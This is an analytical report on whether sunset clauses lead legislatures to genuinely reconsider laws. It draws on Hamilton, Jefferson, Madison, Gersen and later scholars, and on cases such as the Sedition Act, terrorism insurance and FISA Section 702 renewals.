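# Whether sunset clauses make legislatures genuinely reconsider laws

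## What a sunset clause does and what would count as genuine reconsideration

A sunset clause ends a law, a public agency or a legal power on a set date unless the legislature acts to continue it. Legislatures have put such clauses on anti-terrorism powers, tax cuts, bankruptcy codes, weapons bans and state licensing boards. Supporters usually argue that the date makes legislators look again at a law they would otherwise leave alone. Some critics reply that renewal becomes a formality, and others think the date mainly gives bargaining power to whoever can hold up the renewal. Judging these claims requires both evidence about how legislatures behave and a standard for what counts as genuine reconsideration.

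### The default

An ordinary statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it, while a statute with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen holds that the only formal difference between permanent and temporary laws is what happens if the legislature does nothing. A legislature can still repeal a temporary law early or renew it for as long as it likes.

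The default matters because passing a bill is hard. Gersen separates the effort of enacting a law from the effort of maintaining it, which mostly means fending off repeal. Maintaining a law is nearly always easier, since its supporters only have to block a repeal bill at one stage. A sunset clause makes them repeat the work of enactment. It also spares them some work before then, because opponents have little reason to fight for repeal in the second year of a law that expires in the third. Gersen concludes that the total effort could be higher or lower than for a permanent law. The clause reliably shifts much of the work to the expiry date, and to whoever sits in the legislature then.

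A simple calculation illustrates the size of the effect. A federal bill in the United States needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, if we ignore Congress's power to override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber. Suppose each of the three is equally likely to support or oppose a law, and decides independently of the others. Repealing a permanent law requires all three to oppose it, which happens 1 time in 8, so the law survives a challenge 7 times in 8. Renewing a temporary law requires all three to support it, so it is renewed only 1 time in 8. The odds differ, even with the same law and the same politicians holding the same opinions, because a permanent law continues if no bill passes and a temporary one expires.

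In the other six combinations the gates disagree, no bill can pass, and the default settles the matter. More generally, if each gate favours the law with probability p, a permanent law survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)³ and a temporary one wins renewal with probability p³. The gap between them is 3p(1 − p), which shrinks as opinion becomes one-sided:

| Chance that each gate favours the law | Permanent law survives | Temporary law wins renewal |
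| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 97.3% | 34.3% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |

Real gates are not independent, so these figures are not forecasts. Parties, shared voters, shared agency briefings and deals between the leaders of the two chambers all link the gates. If one party holds all three and votes as a block, there is in effect a single gate. A law with even odds then has a one-in-two chance of surviving whether it is permanent or temporary, so the default makes no difference. Divided government can make the default decisive. If two parties share the gates and oppose each other on everything, a permanent law is certain to survive and a temporary one is certain to lapse. A law that passed all three gates last year had support at each, so if it expires soon, its odds at each gate will usually be better than even.

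### Kinds of sunset clause

The simplest sunset clause is an expiry date in a single statute that applies to all or some of its sections. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* calls this a specific sunset provision and contrasts it with a general sunset law, which schedules reviews for a whole class of agencies or programmes.

General sunset laws are found mostly in American states. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) sorts them by reach. Some states review every agency created by statute, some review only licensing and regulatory boards, and others review a selected list of agencies or let the legislature choose as it goes. The interval between expiry dates is typically four to twelve years. The review procedure matters as much as the date. In Washington State, according to the legislature's audit committee, JLARC, a programme's end date is typically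 set seven to ten years ahead. The programme sets performance measures and collects data before then, and the committee's staff review it one year before the date. If the legislature then does nothing, the programme ends.

Expiry dates can also apply to administrative rules, which agencies write under statutory powers. Who must act to keep a rule in force varies. Tennessee's rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, as Cicero Institute's *New Research* describes. Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, a 2023 survey, describes an arrangement in which a regulation expires seven years after its last substantive review unless the agency takes the appropriate action. That pushes the agency to keep its files in order, but the legislature need not consider the rule at all.

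Some time limits apply only to spending. The US Constitution forbids Congress to appropriate money for the army for more than two years at a time, but the army still exists in law when an appropriation expires. Statutes can also authorize spending on a programme for a fixed number of years. The effect of a lapse in that authorization depends on the legislature's next budget. If the legislature keeps appropriating money, the programme continues and the date has served only as a reminder.

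Finally, some clauses require a review but set no expiry date. Since 1998, American law has required the Federal Communications Commission to review its telecommunications rules in every even-numbered year and decide whether competition has made them unnecessary. Gersen mentions this duty alongside temporary laws, but the rules stay in force if nobody acts on the review, as they would under a permanent law. Mercatus Center's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas* argues that such requirements are often weak for this reason. Mercatus is a research centre that favours sunset provisions, so its view is unsurprising, but the comparison is useful because if reviews worked as well without an expiry date, the date would add nothing.

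### Expiring permissions and expiring restrictions

When a law expires, the rules become stricter if it had permitted an otherwise forbidden activity, and looser if it had restricted an otherwise legal one.

The federal independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, worked under an expiring permission. Congress created the office in 1978 for five years, reauthorized it several times and eventually let it lapse, which ended the power to appoint such a prosecutor. The surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, the anti-terrorism law that followed the attacks of September 2001, were also expiring permissions. The federal ban on certain assault weapons, enacted in 1994 with a ten-year limit, was an expiring restriction. Some members of Congress proposed making it permanent, but Congress passed no such bill, and the weapons became lawful again under federal law in 2004.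 A 1998 federal moratorium that stopped states from taxing internet access was also an expiring restriction, and Congress extended it.

A deadlocked Congress helps people wary of government surveillance when surveillance powers are about to expire, but hurts people wary of assault weapons when the ban is about to expire. So nobody can be for or against sunset clauses in general as a form of caution, because the expiry of a permission restricts an activity, while the expiry of a ban allows it.

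### A short history

Temporary laws are older than the United States. By the mid-1770s, Gersen reports, most colonial legislatures had committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws, which suggests the practice was routine. The first federal Congress debated whether its tax on imports, the Impost Act, should have an end date, and James Madison's proposal to include one won. Elbridge Gerry supported an end date because without one the president or a single house could block repeal. The Bankruptcy Act of 1800 had a five-year term, but Congress repealed it after three.

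The best-known early case is the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious writings against the government, Congress or the president. The U.S. Congress passed it in July 1798 and set it to expire on 3 March 1801, the last full day of John Adams's presidency. The same section allowed courts to go on punishing offences committed while the Act was in force. This was an early transition clause, a provision that keeps things begun under a law valid for a time after the law expires. Adams's party, the Federalists, controlled the presidency and both chambers in 1798, according to ProQuest's profile of that Congress.

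In early 1801, after losing the election, the Federalists tried to renew the Sedition Act, even though it would now have protected their rivals. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Federalists and the Sedition Act* reports that the bill failed in the House by 53 votes to 49. Every Republican and four Federalists voted against it, and it would have passed if those four had supported it. The attempt casts doubt on Baugus and Bose's view that the Act's expiry date was not a sunset provision in the modern sense because nobody intended to renew the law.

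The Federalists argued that judges could already punish seditious libel under the common law, and that the Sedition Act protected writers by confining the offence to falsehoods and fixing a modest penalty. On that view, its expiry would make things worse for the press. The argument may have been partly posturing, but when any temporary law expires, the default is whatever underlying law it had displaced.

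Legislatures in the thirteen colonies and early states were already using temporary laws less before the Sedition Act, as they grew more professional. Dorssom (2023), in *Why Do Legislatures Use Sunset Provisions?*, found that between 1757 and 1795, legislatures that paid their members were 37 percent less likely to use sunset provisions. Dorssom argues that amateur legislatures hedged because they were less sure how their laws would turn out. That is plausible, but Dorssom inferred it from pay and workload and did not measure legislators' doubts. Dorssom also calls sunset provisions relatively rare in modern American legislatures, whereas Gersen writes that an overwhelming portion of what Congress enacts is temporary. They probably disagree partly about what to count, since Gersen includes any statute with a clause limiting its duration.

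The word "sunset" came later. In LegiSource's *Sunset Review*, Colorado's legislative staff repeat a claim that it was coined in Colorado for this purpose in the 1970s. The state enacted the first general sunset law, *Concerning Regulatory Agencies, and Establishing a System for the Periodic Review* (Colorado General Assembly, 1976), to end regulation that the public did not need for its protection, according to Woodard and Howe's *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (1989). Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, helped spread the idea to other states, and by Gersen's count about half of them had followed within a few years. The Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Sunset Reviews in Other States* lists 36 states that adopted such laws, six of which repealed them in the 1990s. Baugus and Bose find only three states that never had a sunset law, but they count states that merely attach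 end dates to particular statutes as having one. Congress debated a general sunset law for federal agencies but never passed one.

### A test of genuine reconsideration

A count of renewals and lapses cannot show whether legislators reconsidered anything. A better test asks five questions about each decision.

1. Did anyone gather new evidence? Audits, complaint records, spending figures and testimony about how the law worked in practice all count. The original arguments, repeated, do not.
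2. Did legislators weigh alternatives? Baugus and Bose list four possible results of a sunset review: renewal unchanged, renewal with changes, merger with another body, and termination. A vote on a single text the night before expiry leaves most of these out.
3. Could renewal have failed? Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by the economist Ryan Quandt, warns that sunset dates become "symbolic deadlines" where the threat of expiry is not credible.
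4. Did the content change? A clean renewal changes the date and nothing else of substance.
5. Did legislators answer for a recorded decision? A roll-call vote on the law itself lets voters see who chose what. A renewal tucked into a must-pass bill, one whose failure would be so costly that members attach unrelated measures to it, mostly does not.

In the rest of this report, a legislature genuinely reconsiders a law if it looks at evidence and alternatives and there is a real chance that renewal will fail. Changes to the law's content and a recorded vote are signs of reconsideration. They are worth checking because nobody can directly observe whether a renewal might have failed.

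A legislature can genuinely reconsider a law even if renewal was never much in doubt, since the law may be so useful that no sensible legislature would end it. The test is whether bad findings would have changed enough votes to end the law. The Sedition Act vote of 1801 probably failed this test, although renewal was defeated and the members' votes were recorded. The Federalists argued from experience, claiming that officials had enforced the Act properly. But nearly every vote followed party, so experience probably moved few members in either direction.

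A legislature can genuinely reconsider a law and still pass a clean renewal, which changes only the expiry date. Suppose a state licenses well drillers under a law that ends after six years. Auditors compare well contamination before and after the law, and look at a neighbouring state that only requires drillers to register. A committee drafts a registration bill as a substitute, and several members say they will support it unless the audit shows that licensing works. The audit shows a clear fall in contamination, and both chambers then renew the licensing law by roll call, changing only the date.

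Now suppose the same state limits how much groundwater farms may pump, and the limit expires on 30 June. Majorities in both chambers want to keep it, but a budget dispute delays the renewal bill, and the session ends on 29 June without a committee hearing or vote on it. From 1 July farms may pump as much as they like, even though no legislator decided that they should.

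## The case that an expiry date makes legislators think again

In *Federalist 26*, a newspaper essay of December 1787 urging Americans to ratify the proposed Constitution, Alexander Hamilton defended an expiry date, the two-year limit on army appropriations. Critics feared a standing army and wanted to restrict the legislature's power to keep one in peacetime. Hamilton answered that only two states had shown any support for such a restriction, and that it was better to risk an abuse of power than to endanger public safety by restricting the legislature. The two-year limit was a milder safeguard because Congress could keep an army for as long as it liked, provided it kept voting the money.

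Hamilton thought these votes would make members deliberate, at least every two years, on whether the country needed an army, and then declare their position, in words that Gersen quotes, "by a formal vote in the face of their constituents". He also thought each vote would give the opposition party an occasion to rouse the public, which could then act if the majority was going too far. An opposition doesn't need new evidence to do this, because it can object to a policy that was unwise from the start.

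Hamilton also thought that schemes against a nation's liberties take time, as the Bill of Rights Institute's *Federalist No. 26 eLesson* notes. An army big enough to threaten the country could only grow in stages, so its backers would have to keep their majority through several votes. Gersen illustrates this with two ways of raising military spending by 10 percent a year. A single permanent statute and a series of one-year statutes produce the same spending, but the series requires a new majority every year.

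Gersen finds Hamilton's argument plausible but unproven. If a policy is plainly against the public interest, a later Congress might well repeal it even without an expiry date. The argument is therefore strongest where a president or a single chamber would block repeal.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Two years later, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson went much further and argued that every law should expire. He started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, who may use it during their lives but may not burden those who come after. He argued that a man has no natural right to make his heirs pay his debts out of the land he leaves. Since a generation's rights are only the sum of its members' rights, he reasoned, a generation cannot bind its successors either.

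Jefferson estimated the length of a generation by applying a French table of deaths by age to an imaginary society with 23,994 births every year. He calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a debt or a law would have died, so he argued that any law kept in force longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

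Jefferson foresaw the reply that each generation can repeal whatever laws it dislikes. He thought repeal would be equivalent to expiry only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without impediment. No government works like that, he argued, because representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal has to pass checks. He concluded that temporary laws are easier for the people to control than laws they must repeal. This point does not depend on the rest of his argument. The arithmetic is weaker, since someone who comes of age the year after a law passes would still live under it for 18 years without having had a say.

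Madison, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), called the idea a great one but explained why it would work badly. Some public debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born, who may fairly help to pay them. A constitution that needed regular renewal would lose the respect that comes with age, and if renewal failed, the country might have no government. With ordinary laws, Madison worried most about property. Most property rights depend on statutes, so unless legislators renewed these in time, the rights would disappear and people would fight over what should replace them. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and the uncertainty would discourage steady work and favour the shrewd.

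Madison agreed with Jefferson that passing a law is hard, but argued that the obstacles that make repeal a poor protection against oppression would also make renewal a poor protection against anarchy. He preferred the usual doctrine that people tacitly agree to existing laws unless they say otherwise. Without a doctrine like this, he added, a majority could not bind a minority either, because majority rule itself rests on an agreement that newcomers never expressly made.

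He objected to making every law expire, whether or not anyone doubted it, but he did not oppose temporary laws as such. At the Constitutional Convention he had predicted that legislatures would limit the duration of laws "in doubtful cases", so that those laws would lapse unless renewed instead of lasting until repealed.

### Lowi, Common Cause and the agencies

In the twentieth century, the argument moved from laws to the agencies that administer them. The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. He complained that Congress gave agencies broad powers with few standards for using them, and that the agencies then made policy in partnership with interest groups. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, summarizing the book in *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (2013), describes the result as a withering of the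 institutions through which the public controls government. On this account, an agency can drift for decades without any elected body deciding that it should. An end date would bring the statute back to Congress, which could write clearer instructions.

Common Cause, the citizens' lobby, took up the proposal in the 1970s. In *Lowi's Intent and the Origin of Sunset*, Lowi says the group improved the idea and "innocently, stole" it under a more quotable name. Lowi cared chiefly about how legislatures make laws, but the 1970s campaign, as Gersen describes it, attacked a growing bureaucracy and promised to get rid of agencies and rules that had outlived their use.

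Both versions assume that agencies without an end date rarely face a serious challenge. McKinley's *Sunrises without Sunsets*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this is because a regulatory programme creates a narrow constituency that benefits from it and defends it, so its budget and coverage grow, and the constituency grows with them. Most other people lose too little to organize against it. An end date at least requires the programme's defenders to win a vote to keep it.

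Legislators can be required to vote without a threat of expiry, however. Gersen describes a bill that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1979, under which Congress and the president would have reviewed groups of related agencies on a yearly schedule. The president would have sent recommendations to Congress, and if the committees did not act on them within a year, they would have gone automatically to a vote in each chamber. The bill would have provided Hamilton's public vote without the risk of an agency ending because Congress ran out of time.

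Adler and Walker (2023) make a modern version of Lowi's case. They argue that agencies may be using powers Congress granted decades ago for quite different problems, and that regular reauthorization would bring Congress back to those statutes. They think some statutes need an expiry date to give Congress an incentive to revisit them, but accept that for others the drawbacks of compulsory renewal may outweigh the benefits.

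### Gersen's argument from information

Hamilton and Lowi wanted to hold power to account. Gersen adds an argument about knowledge, which applies even if everyone involved means well.

When a risk is new, nobody knows much about it, so the legislature's first judgement has a significant chance of being wrong. Legislators who decide again in three years can use the original evidence plus whatever has emerged since, so their information should be at least as good.

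Fear makes legislators' first judgement worse. People often estimate how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A plane crash or a terrorist attack therefore seems more likely just after one has happened, and politicians face strong pressure to act. Roger Noll and James Krier had suggested using slow administrative procedures to wait out such panics. Gersen doubts that politicians can always wait, or that they should, because the public may have underrated the danger before. A temporary law lets them act at once without a long commitment, and when it expires, calmer and better informed legislators can correct its mistakes. Gersen calls this a staged decision and compares it to venture capital, where investors fund a new company in instalments and can stop if it disappoints.

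The argument applies only to questions that have a right answer given the facts, such as whether private insurers will cover terrorism. Michigan once passed a temporary law on assisted suicide, but disagreement on that issue is mostly about values, so a few more years of evidence may change few minds.

In *Lasting Legislation*, a reply to Gersen, Kysar (2011) objects that legislatures can correct permanent laws too. In 1993 Congress wrote a ban on foreign visitors with HIV into statute, and in 2008 it removed the ban after scientists had come to agree that such travel posed little health risk. This example supports Kysar's objection less than it seems to, because the correction took fifteen years and came in a bill reauthorizing the American programme against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria abroad. A renewal may therefore have given Congress the opportunity to make it.

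Gersen concedes that permanent law is better where the first judgement is probably right. In that case, an expiry date makes legislators repeat the work of enactment just to keep a good policy, and gives opponents a ready-made chance to end it, while the policy is unlikely to improve. Thomas Tudor Tucker of South Carolina took a stricter view in the first Congress, arguing that a law deserved to be perpetual only if it would be as necessary "on all future occasions" as it was then.

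The value of expiry dates depends heavily on what legislators do with the evidence. In an invented example, a legislature repeals one in ten bad permanent laws and no good ones, and keeping a bad law does as much harm as losing a good one. If expiry dates lead legislators to use the evidence and end six in ten bad laws, while one in ten good laws lapses by accident, the dates do more good than harm when more than one in six laws are bad. If legislators ignore the evidence and two in ten laws of either kind lapse, more than two in three laws must be bad for the dates to be worthwhile.

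### Who gathers the evidence

Some evidence emerges whatever the legislature does, such as scientists' research on a disease. Gersen thinks temporary laws work best when they leave time for such outside research. The main example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shared insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. By the end of that time, the full cost of the September 2001 attacks would be clearer, and forecasters might have adapted their natural disaster models to terrorism.

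Evidence about how people respond to the law itself is less reliable, because the expiry date affects their behaviour. If a legislature suspends a tax on capital gains for two years, investors hurry to sell before the tax returns, so sales rise more than they would under a permanent cut. A firm that expects a costly environmental rule to lapse may put off complying, which makes the rule look less effective than it is. Legislators who don't allow for these effects will be too ready to keep the tax cut and drop the rule. Gersen acknowledges this problem and suspects that it affected the terrorism insurance programme, since insurers may have treated federal help as temporary. Kysar considers it a reason to prefer lasting laws.

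Other evidence exists only if someone has the duty and the budget to collect it. The record of federal regulatory reviews is discouraging. According to the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, every president since Jimmy Carter has told agencies to re-examine their existing rules, but mandatory reviews most often ended with the agency deciding that its regulation needed no changes. Those rules may have been sound, but the agencies were judging their own work. Bennear and Wiener, in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (2021), blame slow progress partly on giving reviews to institutions that don't suit the review's purpose. That purpose may be to check whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, or to learn lessons for future rules.

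In the last weeks of Donald Trump's first term, the US health department tried to use expiry dates to make itself review its regulations. Its rule would have required it to assess most of them every ten years, and to review more fully any that significantly affected small businesses. As the Mercatus Center explains the theory, an agency has a reason to find evidence for keeping a regulation if the regulation will expire without it. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* warns that reviews use up scarce staff time, and that careless ones can make the rules worse.

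In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, the legal scholar Jeffrey Manns (2025) proposes that someone outside the office that wrote a regulation should review it. Manns points out that agencies estimate a regulation's costs and benefits before issuing it, when they have to rely on many assumptions, and seldom go back to check. Manns considers several possible reviewers, including Congress's audit office, the White House office that vets regulations and a new agency, but chooses each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog that already audits the agency's work. Inspectors general would measure the actual costs and benefits of economically significant regulations at regular intervals. If the costs exceeded the benefits, the agency would have to rescind the regulation, modify it, or justify it again with a new analysis.

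A bad finding does not end the regulation automatically, because the agency can choose to justify it again. The scheme avoids accidental lapses and supplies evidence that an expiry date alone does not, but an agency that is attached to its rule may be able to argue successfully for keeping it. Legislators would also have only a small role, since Congress would set up the reviews and inspectors and agencies would then reconsider the regulations. Manns proposes a pilot study to find out how well the scheme works.

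### Whether fear fades by the date

Gersen does not measure how long a scare lasts, and claims only that some biases diminish with time. That is a reasonable guess if people give most weight to recent events. But a legislature picks the expiry date years ahead and cannot know what will be in the news when that date arrives. An attack in the month before the vote would bring the fear back. After a long calm, people who underrated a danger before it first struck may underrate it again and let a useful law expire.

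Legislatures are also often slow enough to calm down before they act. Insurers predicted a crisis on 1 January 2002, when many policies came up for renewal. The House passed a terrorism insurance bill about a month earlier, by 227 votes to 193, but the Senate went into recess without passing one. By April more than a dozen firms were selling terrorism cover, at much lower prices than at the start of the year. Congress did not pass the final Act until November, so some of the early alarm had faded before the three-year term began. Gersen acknowledges this difficulty and points to the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks. Legislators have more to correct when a law written that quickly expires.

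### Whether the second debate is as serious as the first

Even calm legislators with good evidence may not examine a renewal closely. Gersen raises the possibility that temporary laws pass more easily than permanent ones and then get a less intensive review at renewal. If so, a temporary law could receive less scrutiny overall than a permanent one, and bad policies would survive more often.

Gersen's cases are mixed. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it refused to extend a tax break for employer-provided legal services, and the break expired in 1992. Kysar is more pessimistic and argues that legislators often ignore new evidence in favour of views they already hold, especially when the same lobbies return at each expiry date.

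Gersen's theory also predicts more honest lobbying, because lobbyists who will be back in three years have reason to fear punishment if they mislead anyone. The terrorism insurance hearings gave this little support. Industry witnesses said that private insurers could cover natural disasters but not terrorism. But governments had helped insure Americans against natural disasters for decades, and insurance interests had backed bills in three recent Congresses for a similar federal programme for such disasters. Gersen calls this "something of an embarrassment" for the theory.

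The renewal itself showed somewhat stronger signs of genuine reconsideration, since members had alternatives before them and changed the law. Some proposed simply extending the programme for two or three years, and others wanted to change its terms. In 2005 Congress renewed it with higher thresholds for federal help and another expiry date. However, Gersen does not show what evidence persuaded members or how close the programme came to ending.

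## The case that renewal becomes a formality

When Congress renewed the terrorism insurance programme in 2005, it changed the terms. Sceptics think most renewals involve less thought than that. They believe legislators vote to continue a law because its expiry date has arrived, and seldom ask whether they would pass it today. This can happen even when legislators act in good faith, because several ordinary pressures push them towards renewal.

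### The pressures towards routine renewal

One reason renewal becomes a formality is that legislatures are short of time. An expiry date puts a law on the agenda whether or not anything is wrong with it. Lynch (2017), who spent ten years as a lawyer for the House subcommittee that handles surveillance law, points out in *The Virtue of Sunsets?* that even a bill that only changes a date uses up valuable time in both chambers. Such a bill, known as a clean renewal, is the quickest way to prevent a lapse. At the end of 2009, Congress could not agree on three expiring surveillance powers, so it attached a two-month extension to a defence spending bill. It then passed a one-year clean renewal.

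A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that 12 state legislatures had stopped their sunset reviews (cited in Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny*, 2022). The reasons included the time and money that reviews took, low citizen participation and intensive lobbying by vested interests.

By the first expiry date, people also depend on the law. They include the beneficiaries McKinley describes and officials who have built procedures and careers around it. Lynch writes that intelligence agencies must prepare to lose a tool before every last-minute renewal, and that they cannot shut down a surveillance programme instantly. The disruption of stopping a programme is therefore an argument for renewing it, even if it achieves little.

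Politicians can come to depend on a law too. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. In 2024 Donald Trump demanded that Congress "KILL FISA". But after returning to the White House he came to appreciate surveillance powers, as earlier presidents had, according to Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702 Surveillance Powers* (2026).

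Fear of blame matters most for laws meant to prevent disasters. If legislators let a surveillance power lapse and an attack follows, voters may blame them even if the power would not have stopped it, whereas few people will notice if they renew a useless power. A member who doubts that the power works may therefore find it safer to vote to renew it.

Witnesses and officials often remind legislators of this risk. Jaffer, a law professor who heads a national security institute, warned a congressional committee that without renewal the law would return to its state before the 2001 attacks. PBS (2015) reported that when three powers were about to expire that year, Obama administration officials insisted a lapse would make Americans less secure, while civil liberties activists called this nonsense. Baker (2026), a former homeland security official, told a Senate committee about seeing firsthand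 the mistakes that led to the 2001 attacks and wanting to make sure nobody repeated them. Baker has also criticized abuses of FISA and supports reforms, and the warning may well be right. But fear of blame does not always secure a renewal. Congress let the assault weapons ban expire in 2004, and Section 702 lapsed in June 2026.

Gersen's argument for temporary laws assumes that legislators will know more when a law expires than they did when it passed. But the agency under review often holds most of the evidence. In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, Berman (2013, quoted by Molloy and colleagues) concludes that Congress has largely kept relying on incomplete and sometimes misleading information when it reconsiders temporary counterterrorism laws. Berman puts much of the blame on Congress for not requesting the information it would need to judge whether a policy works or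 whether officials abuse it.

Secrecy makes the problem worse. Before the 2026 deadline for Section 702, the Central Intelligence Agency published a fact sheet calling it "the most extensively overseen US intelligence collection tool". Law enforcement and intelligence agencies made a similar case in a 24-page booklet. The Cato Institute (2026), which is wary of government surveillance, called both documents misleading at best. Cato had sued in 2024 for records of abuses, and Reason reported in June 2026 that nobody outside the government yet knew how common the abuses were.

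Finally, supporters of a law can cite each renewal as a reason for the next. Baker reminded senators that Congress had debated and approved Section 702 several times. Jaffer said two other surveillance powers might once have been controversial, but that Congress had consistently renewed them "with little debate". Jaffer meant this as reassurance, though a sceptic could cite the lack of debate as a sign that renewal had become a formality.

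Renewals also change what people compare a law with. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing Surveillance Laws in An Era of Sunset Provisions* notes that expiry dates make it tricky to report whether Congress is expanding or narrowing the law, because the old law returns unless Congress passes something new. Suppose the old law let an agency search 20 kinds of record, last year's temporary law allowed 100, and a renewal bill would allow 80. The bill would cut the agency's powers by a fifth from last year's level, but leave them four times as broad as they would be if Congress did nothing. Legislators who have got used to the temporary law will probably compare the bill with last year's powers.

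### Calabresi's verdict on the states

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982) that states had abolished "only trivial regulations" under their sunset laws, and that these would probably have gone even without "the complex sunset structure" (quoted in Gersen).

Calabresi did not measure what would have happened without the sunset laws, and introduced that part of the claim with "one may guess". The book appeared only six years after Colorado passed the first general sunset law, and expiry dates were four to twelve years apart, so many agencies had faced one review at most. Calabresi counted what the states had abolished, so agencies that survived in a different form did not count as successes. A 1984 study of Tennessee by William Lyons and Patricia Freeman, which Gersen cites, argued that sunset legislation had increased review of agencies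 there.

According to McKinley, Calabresi agreed that Congress and the agencies were neglecting their duty to update old laws, but instead of sunset laws he wanted courts to decide when a statute had become obsolete. Gersen reports that general sunset laws quickly fell out of favour after the late 1970s because reviews required a lot of work from agencies and committees and seemed to bring few certain benefits. The Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* later reported economic gains from state sunset laws, which would be surprising if those laws removed only trivial rules.

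### Finn on deliberation

John Finn's *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010) examined anti-terrorism laws in several countries. According to Molloy and colleagues, Finn found that such laws very rarely expire. But Finn argued that counting how many laws end is the wrong way to judge sunset clauses. Finn wrote that they work if they deliver "the informational, distributive and deliberative benefits they promise".

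Gersen had already described the informational benefit, and Hamilton the deliberative one. The distributive benefit concerns who holds power. Gersen, for example, argues that temporary laws strengthen the legislature against the executive. On Finn's view, a parliament could renew a detention power ten times and still be using its sunset clause well, if it reviewed how the police had used the power each time and adjusted the rules. A vote without such a review would not be enough, even if it ended the law.

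When a sunset clause triggers a poor review, the clause seems partly at fault, since whoever drafts it can decide what kind of review it requires. Molloy and colleagues blame the review rather than the clause, but they also complain that many clauses let a legislature extend a law by simple approval, without any explicit duty to examine how the law has worked. They describe British renewal debates that were short and poorly attended. In a foreword to their study, the parliamentary scholar Philip Norton supports requiring an independent reviewer to report to the legislature before it votes.

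### How an emergency measure becomes normal

Berman argues that when renewal is a formality, a sunset clause can do harm beyond wasting time. Legislators who worry about a severe anti-terrorism law insist on an expiry date, then let the law pass once they get it. The promised reconsideration fails to correct the law's mistakes, so the clause helps entrench the policy those legislators wanted to limit.

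Berman argues that the later review fails because supporters of sunset clauses make inaccurate assumptions about how the world will have changed by the expiry date and overlook the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy. Norton warns that the promise of a review can also give legislators a false sense of security when a law is being passed, so that they take too much on trust. Molloy and colleagues quote the legal scholars Antonios Kouroutakis and Sofia Ranchordás, who call the result "a clever political trap".

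An emergency measure can gradually become normal. Legislators first accept it because the danger is acute and the law will end soon. At the first renewal, the danger has not clearly passed, and officials now use the power in their daily work. A few renewals later, members who took no part in the original debate treat the power as an established part of the law and may drop the expiry date. The legislature never has to decide that it wants the measure in ordinary times. When Congress renewed the expiring powers of the USA PATRIOT Act in 2006, it made all but three permanent.

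*Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-terrorism Law*, published by the Canadian policy institute IRPP, warns of "gradual normalization," in which anti-terrorism laws may fade from public consciousness and escape scrutiny. It recommends regular reports by an independent expert, which would preserve a record of the main problems even as the members of parliamentary committees change.

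Whether sunset clauses cause this harm depends on what would have happened without them. Underhill and Ayres (2022) suggest that the clauses affect whether lawmakers reach the compromises needed to pass a law, so in some cases the alternative may have been no law, or a milder one. In others, a frightened legislature would have passed the same measure permanently, and the sunset clause at least gave opponents another chance to fight it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, accuses critics of mistaking correlation for causation. Legislatures attach expiry dates to the most controversial powers they grant, so those powers would often go too far even if the dates had no effect.

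Lauenroth also points to the 2001 and 2002 laws authorizing military force, and argues that expiry dates could have reduced many of their problems. Presidents relied on the 2001 law, which had no expiry date, for many years after the attacks that prompted it. Evidently an emergency power can become normal without any renewals, so repeated renewal cannot be the only cause of normalization. Berman's argument is most convincing where the promise of a review won the deciding votes for a law but nobody then required the review.

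### Replies to the sceptics

One reply is that the prospect of review can improve an agency's conduct. Baugus and Bose argue that sunset review makes a legislature's veto power credible and gives the legislature influence over an agency's agenda. An agency that expects awkward questions may deal with complaints or drop a doubtful practice before the review. Its renewal might then look like a formality because the agency has already done what the legislature wanted.

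Even a small risk of losing a law can deter an agency from breaking the rules. If losing its powers would hurt an agency 100 times as much as breaking a rule would help it, the agency should obey the rule as long as breaking it would raise the chance of non-renewal by more than one percentage point. But this incentive disappears if the legislature will renew the law whatever happens, or never learns about the breach. The agency might also put its effort into publicity instead of compliance. Section 702 gives some reason to doubt that expiry dates deter misuse. Congress had to renew it periodically, yet Lauenroth describes revelations that people within the Federal Bureau of Investigation had misused it. They might have misused a permanent power more, but the expiry dates did not prevent abuse.

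Defenders of sunset clauses also argue that a renewal may show that the law works. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged Congress to renew the expiring PATRIOT Act powers because they had been useful in investigations and there were no documented abuses. If so, renewal was sensible, but the lack of documented abuses would have been more persuasive if outsiders had been able to look for them. Human Rights First (2015) argued for an expiry date on a new authorization of military force, and saw such dates as a chance to refine a law as well as renew it.

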